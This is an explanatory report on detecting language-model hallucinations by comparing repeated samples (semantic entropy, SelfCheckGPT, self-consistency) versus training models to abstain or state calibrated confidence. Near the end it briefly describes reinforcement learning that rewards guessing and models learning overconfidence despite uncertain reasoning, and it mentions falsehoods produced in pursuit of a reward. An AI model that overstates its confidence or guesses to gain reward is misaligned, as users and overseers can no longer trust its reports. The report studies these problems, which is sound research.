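# Detecting Hallucinations by Repeated Sampling versus Training Models to Abstain

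## What hallucination, confidence and abstention mean

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, presents as fact. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to give a date only if it had the answer. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

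Each of those dates is plausible, but they cannot all be true. Sampling-based detectors build on this observation by drawing several answers to one question and treating disagreement among them as a sign of error. Other methods train the model to reply "I don't know" where it would otherwise have produced a date. Comparing the two approaches requires some terms, mostly from probability.

### Why one question gets several answers

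A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software then picks a token according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until the answer is complete.

When asked for Albert Einstein's birthday, which appears many times in the training text, a model assigns nearly all the probability to one date. If the text mentions a person's birthday once or never, the model spreads the probability over many dates. If the probability were spread evenly across the year, three sampled answers would all differ about 99 times in 100. Sampling doesn't mark the chosen date as a guess, so the answer has the same form as the one for Einstein.

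A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model samples a token. If the model gives a token a raw score *z*, the probability of that token at temperature *T* is exp(*z*/*T*) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become 78, 20 and 2 percent. At temperature 2 the leading token drops to 47 percent and the other two rise. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. Changing the temperature changes how often less likely answers appear but doesn't add knowledge to the model.

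A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which should make its answers repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a large model from the Chinese Qwen family received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City. The responses differed because of server load. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds rounded numbers. This can change the results slightly, which is enough to change the model's choice between two nearly tied tokens. When the company's engineers kept the order of addition constant, all 1,000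 responses were identical.

Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. A detector that counted every difference in wording as disagreement would wrongly flag them as a possible hallucination. The best-known sampling method therefore uses semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning.

### Arbitrary errors and repeated errors

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used semantic entropy, a measure developed at Oxford, to detect one kind of error, which they named confabulation. A confabulation is a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the sampling draws. For example, when asked under identical instructions for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model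 sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly named G12D.

Other errors can recur in every sample. If the training text is full of a common misconception, the model may repeat it each time, and sampling again will not reveal the error. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulations from such errors, and also from systematic failures of reasoning and falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward. In a University of Oxford (2024) announcement, Farquhar said that the method will not catch consistent mistakes and that the most dangerous failures are the confident and systematic ones.

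In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a strict test to measure how common self-consistent errors are. When a model's answer at temperature 0 was wrong, they drew 15 more at temperature 0.5 and counted the error as self-consistent only if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the errors that varied between draws fell sharply as the models grew, while the self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. The experiment did not test today's much stronger models, but if the pattern extends to them, repeated sampling can detect a shrinking share of the errors that remain.

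The two kinds are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, it always answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. The answers disagree somewhat, which a detector could pick up, but none of them is right, and the error comes from how the model processes letters rather than from a missing fact. A related model that spelled the word out step by step counted correctly.

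Researchers also disagree about terms. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reserves "confabulation" for errors that the model never hedges and that no rephrasing, change of instruction or sampling setting corrects. It calls an error that some variant corrects a "semantic illusion". By these definitions the sotorasib answer is a semantic illusion, but Farquhar and colleagues (2024) treat it as a standard example of confabulation, even though Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers. This report uses "confabulation" as Farquhar and colleagues do.

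Kim and colleagues also argue that a wrong answer counts as a hallucination only if the model expresses no doubt about it. They collected papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences, and 35 percent of these defined the term in terms of confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they then surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 had done so in their own work. Hallucination rates from different papers may therefore measure different things.

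### Calibration and abstention

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. Suppose a model gives twenty answers, each with 75 percent confidence. If fifteen are right, the model is well calibrated at that confidence level. If only ten are right, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

A model's confidence can be measured by asking the model to state it or by sampling its answers repeatedly. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of 4,326 short factual questions, and used both methods to measure calibration. In the first, each model stated a percentage next to its answer. Accuracy rose with the stated percentages, but they were consistently too high. In the second, each model answered the same question 100 times at temperature 1, and the share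 of the most frequent answer was taken as its confidence, so an answer that appeared 60 times counted as 60 percent. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model, and for OpenAI's o1-preview it roughly equaled frequency.

A model can be well calibrated without knowing the answer. If it gave every date a 1 in 365 chance of being an unknown person's birthday, it would be perfectly calibrated. If it then had to name a date, it would be wrong 364 times out of 365, and the date alone would not convey the low probability the model had given it.

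A model can convey uncertainty by abstaining, which means declining to answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a model that refuses every question makes no mistakes but is useless. The model has to abstain on the right questions, and any rule for choosing them trades coverage, the share of questions that get an answer, against errors. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) traces this trade-off to Chow's 1970 work on prediction with an option to reject. It also cites several recent evaluations in which language models, including strong commercial ones, often answered when they should have abstained.

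*Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The o4-mini model abstained on 1 percent of the questions, got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 percent, got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong. Its error rate was 49 points lower, while its accuracy was only 2 points lower. Because these are different models, the comparison does not isolate the effect of abstaining, but it does show that ranking them by correct answers alone would put o4-mini ahead.

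### How to score a detector

A detector gives each answer a risk score, and someone has to judge whether the scores are any good. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector gets 1, and coin-flipping gets 0.5. Here is an invented set of five answers:

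| Answer | Risk score | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | right |
| B | 0.2 | right |
| C | 0.4 | wrong |
| D | 0.6 | right |
| E | 0.9 | wrong |

Pairing each of the two wrong answers (C and E) with each of the three right ones (A, B and D) makes six pairs. E scores above all three right answers, and C scores above A and B but below D. The detector therefore orders five of the six pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 0.83.

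The same table shows the trade-off. With no filter, three of the five answers are right. Withholding answers that score above 0.8 leaves four, of which three are right. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 also removes D, which was right, so only two of the remaining three are right. At 0.3, both remaining answers are right, but three of the five questions go unanswered. AUROC summarizes how well the scores order the answers, and whoever runs the system still has to choose the cut-off.

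Now suppose E is an error the model repeats on every draw. A detector that measures disagreement scores it 0. Only two of the six pairs are then in the right order, so the AUROC drops to 0.33, worse than chance.

Real models show a similar pattern. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for a version sensitive to wording as well as meaning. Those tests combined all kinds of error, but Tan and colleagues measured varied and repeated errors separately. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trivia questions, semantic entropy scored 0.92 on errors that varied across samples and 0.52 on errors that repeated. With a Mistral model and science questions, it scored 0.36 on repeated errors.

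Calibration can change while AUROC stays the same. Halving every score in the table leaves the order unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.83, but each score now represents half the probability it did before. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) makes this point about temperature scaling, a standard correction that brings a model's confidence closer to its accuracy without reordering the answers.

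The way confidence is measured also matters. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of question answering in conversation, compared the confidence a model stated with the likelihood it assigned to its answer. On the first turn, stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.564), while likelihood separated them much better (about 0.85). After a second turn that pressed the model to change its answer, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.729 and that of likelihood fell to 0.630. A claim that a model "knows when it is wrong" is therefore hard to assess without knowing the measure and the setting.

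### Judging an answer or changing the model

A detector assesses a model's output at the time of use, without changing the model. The surrounding system can then act on the result. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), the Oxford group's plain-language account of its own method, lists the options: refuse the question, get extra help with it, or point out the doubtful claims in a longer text. An operator can use the same model for a medical service and a pub quiz and set a different cut-off for each.

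Training a model to abstain changes what it writes. The model develops a tendency to decline some questions and answer others, and it keeps that tendency wherever people use it. The user sees one reply and needs no second system. Whether the model declines the right questions depends on what the training rewarded.

An instruction can also make a model more likely to abstain, though not reliably. Kim and colleagues sorted the questions that two small models got wrong. When they added an instruction permitting "I don't know", the share of these questions on which the models never corrected or hedged their errors fell from 36 to 4 percent, mostly because the models expressed uncertainty instead. DeepSeek-V3 had similar permission in the birthday test but still gave three dates.

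On published tests, detectors that compare repeated samples work to a useful degree, at least against errors that vary between samples. AI companies mostly describe other remedies: training models to decline or to state their confidence, giving them search, and rewriting the tests that reward guessing. For example, Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, open their paper with a model that gave three different birthdays for the same person, an error that comparing samples would have exposed. They mention such comparisons in one sentence of their literature review, then propose changing how the main benchmarks award points. A year earlier, OpenAI researchers had shown with SimpleQA that the frequency of an answer tracks its accuracy. It is unclear why products make so little visible use of a signal that needs only a few extra samples, partly because companies publish little about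 what runs between a model and its users.

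## The case for comparing several sampled answers

Repeated sampling can help choose an answer as well as judge one. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google (2022) used chain-of-thought prompting, in which a few examples in the prompt lead a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They drew 40 chains of reasoning per question at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 and kept the most common final answer. The usual practice had been to generate one chain by taking the most probable token at each step, and to accept its answer.

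"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" introduced a method that samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common answer. This works if several lines of reasoning lead to the right answer while faulty ones lead to different wrong answers. In the paper's opening example, about a woman who sells eggs, two chains reach $18 by different routes and a third makes a mistake, so the vote returns $18.

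On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. The gain was smaller on a set of science questions where PaLM already did well (85.2 to 88.7 percent). When LaMDA, another Google model, had to join the last letters of four words, a task mostly beyond it, its accuracy was 8.2 percent with or without voting.

The team also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its chain of reasoning, adjusted for length. PaLM's score on GSM8K hardly changed (74.1 percent), because the model assigned similar probabilities to all its chains, whether they were right or wrong. Agreement between chains therefore provided information about correctness that a single chain's probability did not.

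Voting only works when software can match the answers, such as numbers or letters. Wang and colleagues suggested that it could extend to open text with a way to measure whether two answers agree or contradict each other. Much of the work on detectors has gone into finding that measure.

### Checking a passage sentence by sentence

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), at Cambridge, applied the idea to whole passages in *SelfCheckGPT*. They wanted a check that needed neither token probabilities, which ChatGPT did not return at the time, nor a fact-checking database, which covers only the facts someone has put into it.

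SelfCheckGPT takes the passage that the user would see, draws 20 more from the same prompt at temperature 1, and scores each sentence of the original against them. A score near 0 means that the samples support the sentence, and a score near 1 suggests a hallucination. The team tried five ways of scoring:

- The BERTScore variant finds the most similar sentence in each sample and averages the similarity.
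- The question-answering variant writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence and counts how often the samples lead to a different answer from the original passage.
- The word-count variant looks for the word in the sentence that is rarest across the samples.
- The entailment variant uses a small model to estimate how likely it is that each sample contradicts the sentence.
- The prompt variant asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence, yes or no, and averages the replies.

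To test them, the team had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. Of these sentences, 27 percent were accurate, 33 percent contained some error, and 40 percent were wholly made up. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are false, averaged over all cut-offs. A detector that guesses at random gets a score equal to the share of false sentences in the data. The right-hand column covers a harder task, finding the wholly made-up sentences in passages that were not entirely made up.

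| Method | Any false sentence | Made-up sentences in mixed passages |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 93.4 | 53.2 |
| Entailment | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| Word count | 85.6 | 41.0 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 40.1 |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 46.0 |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities (best version) | 87.5 | 38.9 |
| Guessing | 73.0 | 29.7 |

The two best variants clearly beat GPT-3's own probabilities, but the other three did not on the easier task. Sampling alone was therefore not enough, and the method of comparing the answers mattered a great deal. The scores in the middle column are high partly because GPT-3 got so much wrong that guessing scored 73.

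The researchers then replaced the 20 samples with the real opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article. The prompt variant's score barely changed on the easier task (93.6) but rose from 53.2 to 65.3 on the harder one. The model's other answers were a fair substitute for a source when most of the text was false, but a poorer one when true and false sentences were mixed.

Manakul and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mostly biographies and that one sentence can mix true and false claims. The prompt variant also requires a lot of computation. With eight sentences per passage and 20 samples, it calls the judging model about 160 times, although four samples did nearly as well as 20. Others are still extending the variants that need less computation. *SelfCheck-Eval*, for example, adapts the word-counting variant so that words with very similar meanings count together.

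### Semantic entropy step by step

The Oxford group started from entropy, which in probability theory measures how widely a distribution spreads. It is 0 when one outcome has all the probability, and it rises as more outcomes share it. In *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar showed why the entropy of a model's raw text is misleading. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. If these count as three different answers, the entropy is 0.94. But the first two mean the same thing, and grouping them gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.33. Semantic entropy is the entropy calculated after grouping answers by meaning.

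Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 version of the calculation begins with ten answers to the same prompt, sampled at temperature 1. The researchers also sample one answer at temperature 0.1, which they treat as the model's best attempt and grade.

Next, software groups the ten answers by meaning, using entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. The software compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. Every comparison includes the question, because a short answer such as "Paris" makes a complete claim only when read as a reply to a question such as "What is the capital of France?" Either a small model trained for the purpose or a general one with a suitable prompt can judge entailment. For sentence-length answers,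 the researchers chose GPT-3.5, whose judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

The third step gives each group a probability. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. To avoid penalizing long answers, the method averages the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. It then adds up the resulting values within each group and scales the totals so that they sum to 1. If *P*(*C*ᵢ) is the probability of group *i*, the semantic entropy is

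SE = −Σ *P*(*C*ᵢ) ln *P*(*C*ᵢ)

with the sum running over all groups. Finally, the operator sets a cut-off, and the system treats any question above it as risky.

Some companies do not reveal token probabilities. For their models there is a discrete version, in which the probability of a group is simply its share of the answers. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times and says Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once:

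| Group | Share | −share × ln(share) |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Sydney | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The entropy is 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. A cut-off of 0.5 would flag this question, but a cut-off of 1 would not.

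The score applies to the question as a whole, so it is 0.90 whether the user received "Canberra" or "Sydney". CVS Health's *Semantic Density* demonstrates a later method, semantic density, that uses the same ingredients to score each response separately.

CVS Health's *Semantic Entropy*, a public demonstration from the same American health company, shows the calculation on real output. GPT-4.1-mini answered 200 multiple-choice questions eleven times each. On one question, where the right answer was A, it chose E seven times and A four times. The discrete entropy was 0.655 and the version with token probabilities gave 0.669, so hiding the probabilities made little difference here. On another question it chose B all eleven times, so the entropy was 0 even though the right answer was A.

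### The 2023 and 2024 experiments

Kuhn and colleagues first tried the method on OPT, a family of openly available models with up to 30 billion parameters. On trivia questions, ten samples contained an average of 3.9 different meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, and semantic entropy gave 0.83. On questions about a supplied text, counting gave 0.66 and semantic entropy gave 0.77.

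The 2024 paper in *Nature* made the test harder and broader. According to OATML, it used newer models, more subjects and whole-sentence answers, and its formula weighted each group of answers by probability instead of counting all groups equally. The team also fixed token-handling bugs that had made the 2023 results look worse than they should have.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models: Llama 2 Chat in three sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct in two sizes, and Mistral Instruct. Each model answered 400 questions from each of five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, real Google queries and elementary maths problems. Some datasets come with passages that contain the answers. The team left these passages out because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. GPT-4 graded the answers against the reference answers, and the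 team checked its grading against human judgement.

Semantic entropy outperformed three other detectors on average. Naive entropy doesn't group answers by meaning. *P*(True) prompts the model with its own sampled answers and up to 20 graded examples, then uses the probability the model gives to its main answer being "true" as its confidence. Embedding regression trains a simple classifier on the model's internal state to predict whether the answer will be right. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for *P*(True), 0.691 for naive entropy and 0.687 for embedding regression. Its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

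Grouping answers by meaning can prevent differences in wording from being flagged as confabulations. When asked which sector of construction refineries and mills belong to, Llama 2 gave the industrial sector in several different wordings. Naive entropy flagged this as a confabulation, but semantic entropy did not. Both measures flagged the same model's response about the function of STARD10, a protein that transports lipids. The model said it regulates a growth pathway, the cell's skeleton and the exchange of DNA during cell division.

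The team also measured the benefit of refusing the riskiest questions. For each cut-off, they dropped the questions with the highest entropy (the top fifth, for example) and computed the model's accuracy on the rest. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, accuracy was higher with semantic entropy than with any of the three alternatives.

These scores also count errors that the model repeats in every sample, so the authors call them a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) found that on one dataset, about 12 percent of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's hallucinations were identical in all ten samples.

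Long answers needed extra steps because a paragraph makes many claims. When the Oxford team regenerated a sentence of a biography, the model might write about the person's family one time and their profession the next, which looks like disagreement but isn't evidence of whether either statement is true. So the team had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, then used it to split the text into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times without seeing the claim. The team computed the discrete entropy of the three answers plus the original claim, and averaged it over the six questions.

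Checking a single claim thus takes 18 new answers. The method separated true claims from false ones better than either a version of *P*(True) or asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was likely to be true. But once the system had rejected the riskiest 20 percent of claims, *P*(True) was slightly more accurate on the rest. Most of the procedure's errors came from the generated questions, which sometimes did not address the claim's main point.

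The 2024 paper is the founding result for semantic entropy, but developers have since replaced every model it tested with far more capable ones. It also reported that *P*(True) improved with model size and might become more competitive in very capable models. The ranking of detectors varies in newer comparisons. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that the best choice depends on the task and the model.

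### What recommends the method

Comparing samples doesn't require correct answers to train on. Embedding regression needed hundreds of graded answers, and its performance dropped when the training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. This kind of mismatch is normal for a company that opens its chatbot to the public, because it cannot know in advance what people will ask. Farquhar and colleagues emphasize most the questions to which people don't know the answer, where it is still possible to check whether a model's answers agree even though no one can label training examples.

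Since nothing in the model changes, an outside user can apply the discrete version to a commercial model through its ordinary interface. In *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 1,670 questions from the British specialist exams in obstetrics and gynaecology, ten times each. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.76, close to the 2024 average, and the discrete version did about as well. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own wording, reached 0.62. Semantic entropy scored 0.97 on 105 questions that specialists graded by hand, but this figure deserves less weight than the 0.76 because it comes from so few questions.

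Farquhar and colleagues observe that asking a model whether a claim is true should work very well if the model can identify the gaps in its knowledge. In their biography test, comparing answers worked much better than asking directly. They conclude that models' answers contain more information about those gaps than direct questions bring out. They tested GPT-4 in 2023, and the difference between the two methods may have narrowed since, because training aims to reduce it.

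Finally, operators have the advantage of setting the cut-off themselves, but choosing a good one takes work, as the CVS Health demonstration shows. Its software converts entropy into a confidence score between 0 and 1 and picks the cut-off with the best F1 score, a common compromise between accepting only right answers and accepting every right answer. This gave a cut-off of 0.72. The question on which GPT-4.1-mini chose the wrong letter seven times out of eleven scored 0.727, so it would have passed. On the half of the questions held back for testing, 77.9 percent of the accepted answers were right, hardly more than the 77.5 percent on the full set with no filter. Most of the answers were right, and the F1 score does not improve when a filter rejects many right answers along with the wrong ones, so a hospital would need to choose its cut-off by some other rule.

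### Errors in grouping the answers

Every step after sampling depends on correctly judging which answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues checked the groupings by hand and found that the small entailment model was right in 92.7 percent of cases on trivia questions and 95.5 percent on questions about a supplied text.

In the remaining errors, the software either separates answers that belong together or groups answers that don't. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the software put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. It also grouped "brain" with "central nervous system" when the question was which organ encephalitis inflames, although only "brain" is correct. Wrongly separating answers raises the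 entropy and causes false alarms, while wrongly grouping them lowers it and can hide an error.

OATML replies that whether two answers mean the same thing depends on the context. It advises anyone who wants to use the method in a product to look at real examples from their own field first. It also reports that judging whether two answers agree is generally much easier for models than answering the original question. For the biographies, the team loosened the rule and counted two answers as equal if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Under that rule, the two BSkyB answers could share a group.

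In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue that the main weakness of this whole family of methods is how they compare answers. Researchers had mostly invented new ways to turn comparisons into a score, while relying on models built for other tasks to make the comparisons. Hoche and colleagues tested these models on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. Entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and a longer sentence. General-purpose sentence encoders made the opposite mistake, giving a similarity of 0.91 to answers that differed only in the key fact.

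Their remedy is a small model trained for this one comparison. They sampled many answers from a Llama model, had a second model mark each as right or wrong, and trained the comparer to place right answers to the same question close together and wrong ones further away. Adding the comparer to existing detectors improved results in 120 of 126 settings, and the best combination reached an average AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest method without it. Training the comparer requires marked answers, though it then worked on datasets it had not seen. Their diagnosis also concerns small entailment models and encoders, whereas the main results of 2024 used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment.

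For very short answers, the grouping step may do more harm than good. *Anchor and Check* (2026) compared a small entailment model with plain text matching on two sets of short-answer questions. Every agreement-based method had a lower AUROC with entailment than with text matching, by 1.1 to 2.6 points. In a sample of 200 pairs that the entailment model had merged, 8 percent clearly did not belong together. Names and numbers can be paraphrased in few ways, so the benefit of merging paraphrases is small and the harm from wrong merges outweighs it.

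The score can still be useful when answers are grouped poorly. In the test by Penny-Dimri and colleagues, grouping by meaning succeeded on only 30 percent of the exam questions, yet the entropy remained informative even where the grouping was incomplete. An uncertain model tends to produce many different answers, so even a rough count of them gives some evidence of uncertainty.

### Questions with several good answers

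Disagreement between answers points to error only if the question has one right answer. "Who won the World Cup in 2019?" has several, including the United States in women's football, South Africa in rugby and England in men's cricket. A model that knows all this and picks one at random each time will have a high entropy without ever being wrong. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) deals with such cases by having the model answer several clarified versions of the question. It sorts the answers to all the versions into one shared set of groups, then computes the entropy within each version and for the whole pool. If the answers agree within each version but differ between versions, the question was ambiguous and the model may well know the facts.

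When a question is clear but has many acceptable answers, ten samples are too few even to measure the spread. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that the discrete version ignores every meaning that did not come up in the samples. They borrowed a correction from ecologists, who estimate how many species live in a forest after seeing only some of them. A species seen once suggests that others remain unseen. If *n* is the number of samples and *f* the number of meanings that appeared exactly once, the samples cover an estimated 1 − *f*/*n* of the possibilities. In the Australian example, Melbourne was the only answer that appeared exactly once in ten samples, so the estimated coverage is 90 percent, and the standard correction raises the entropy from 0.90 to about 1.06 nats.

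McCabe and colleagues combined this with a second estimate, based on how strongly the answers entail one another, because the ecologists' formula breaks down when all the samples differ. They tested the combined estimate on five models of up to 12 billion parameters, taking the entropy from 100 samples as the true value. On biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers, the correction more than halved the average squared error of the ten-sample estimate for every model. They also built a set of 131 questions with up to 722 acceptable answers each, and the corrected estimate was closer to the true value there too. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) describes a way to search for the missing meanings directly, by steering the model towards answers that differ in meaning from those it has already given.

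Both refinements measure the spread of answers more accurately, but neither shows whether widely spread answers are correct. If a model is asked to name a river in Europe, for example, a more accurate estimate of the entropy will be higher, even though every answer may be correct. The experiments of 2023 and 2024 mostly used questions with a single reference answer, so their AUROC figures do not apply to requests that have many correct answers.

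Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, object to relying on samples from a single model. A model can concentrate its probability on one answer because the evidence supports it or because its training happened to settle there, and its samples look the same in both cases. The paper's method trains several slightly different small add-ons to the same model and records the lowest and highest probability that any of them gives to each answer. The system answers only if one candidate's lowest probability exceeds the highest probability of every other candidate. Otherwise, it returns the candidates it could not rule out. At the same share of questions answered, this method was up to 19 percentage points more accurate than semantic entropy on questions about a supplied text. It requires access to the model's parameters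 and a round of training, so outside users of a closed commercial model cannot apply it.

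## The case for training models to abstain and state confidence

A developer who can change a model's parameters can train it to state its confidence or answer "I don't know", so that a single answer shows how uncertain the model is. In a long text, a trained model could mark only the one date that is doubtful.

Training could also address errors that a model repeats in every sample, which sampling-based detectors miss. A developer who has the right answer to a question that the model consistently gets wrong can train it to abstain on that question. Getting the model to abstain on questions not seen in training is harder, and the methods differ most on this point.

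### Early work on stated confidence

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further on selected examples) to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. Confidence that a model writes out, in words or as a number, is called verbalized confidence. For each type of problem, they had GPT-3 answer 100 questions and used the share it got right as the label. If it solved 30 percent of a certain kind of subtraction problem, they labelled every example of that kind 30 percent, whether or not that answer was right. The labels were therefore crude, and "10 × 10 = 100" could be labelled with low confidence because GPT-3 failed at most two-digit multiplication.

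The training examples were all addition and subtraction problems. The team then tested the model on problems with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy was 65 percent on these problems and 21 percent on addition and subtraction, so good calibration required higher confidence than the training examples had shown. On the multi-answer problems, stated confidence was off by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 34 for the probability that GPT-3 assigned to its own answer and 31 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, however, stated confidence was off by 19 points and the constant guess by only 9.

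Lin and colleagues tested whether the model could have been following superficial rules, such as treating problems with big numbers as hard, and found that these rules could not account for the result.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, studied self-evaluation in models of up to 52 billion parameters. It tested *P*(True), the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is true, which the Oxford group later compared with semantic entropy. This estimate was reasonably well calibrated with 20 worked examples in the prompt, but not without examples. On short answers, the model judged an answer better when it first saw five of its own sampled answers, including the one it was judging.

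Models were worse at judging their own answers than answers written by people, perhaps because they were overconfident in their own. The title of *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) suggests that this problem persists.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, before answering, whether they would get a question right, and called this estimate *P*(IK), for "I know". To make the training data, they drew 30 answers to each trivia question and recorded the share that were right. An output added to the model then learned to predict that share. The table gives the AUROC of the largest model's predictions, first after training on trivia alone and then after training on the first four tasks together.

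| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Maths word problems (never in training) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Training on trivia carried over well to arithmetic but poorly to the other tasks. The last row is the most encouraging because more varied training improved predictions on a task the model had not practised. The confidence levels transferred less well than their ordering. After training on trivia alone, the model gave uniformly low estimates for story completion.

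A model could achieve a high AUROC by learning which questions are hard for any model, rather than which ones it can answer itself. To separate the two, the team compared two models of similar ability that had trained on different text. Each predicted its own success only slightly better than the other's. General difficulty may therefore explain much of the result. A model that relies on it will abstain on some questions that look hard but that it could answer, and guess on some that look easy but that it can't.

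### How reinforcement learning damages calibration

Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second model that has learned which answers people prefer. For maths and similar subjects, software can often check the answer directly and score it 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise.

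With this right-or-wrong reward, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 on average and an abstention earns 0, so guessing never lowers the expected reward. Stated confidence has no effect on the reward, so nothing in the training keeps it accurate.

Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested a version of their model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and its calibration looked very poor. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests. The training had concentrated the model's probability on a few well-rewarded responses, and the higher temperature spread it out again. The researchers warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could correct. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI likewise found that the model was less well calibrated after this kind of training than before.

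OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with that model, similarly warns that a model may learn to be overconfident even when its own reasoning indicates uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward.

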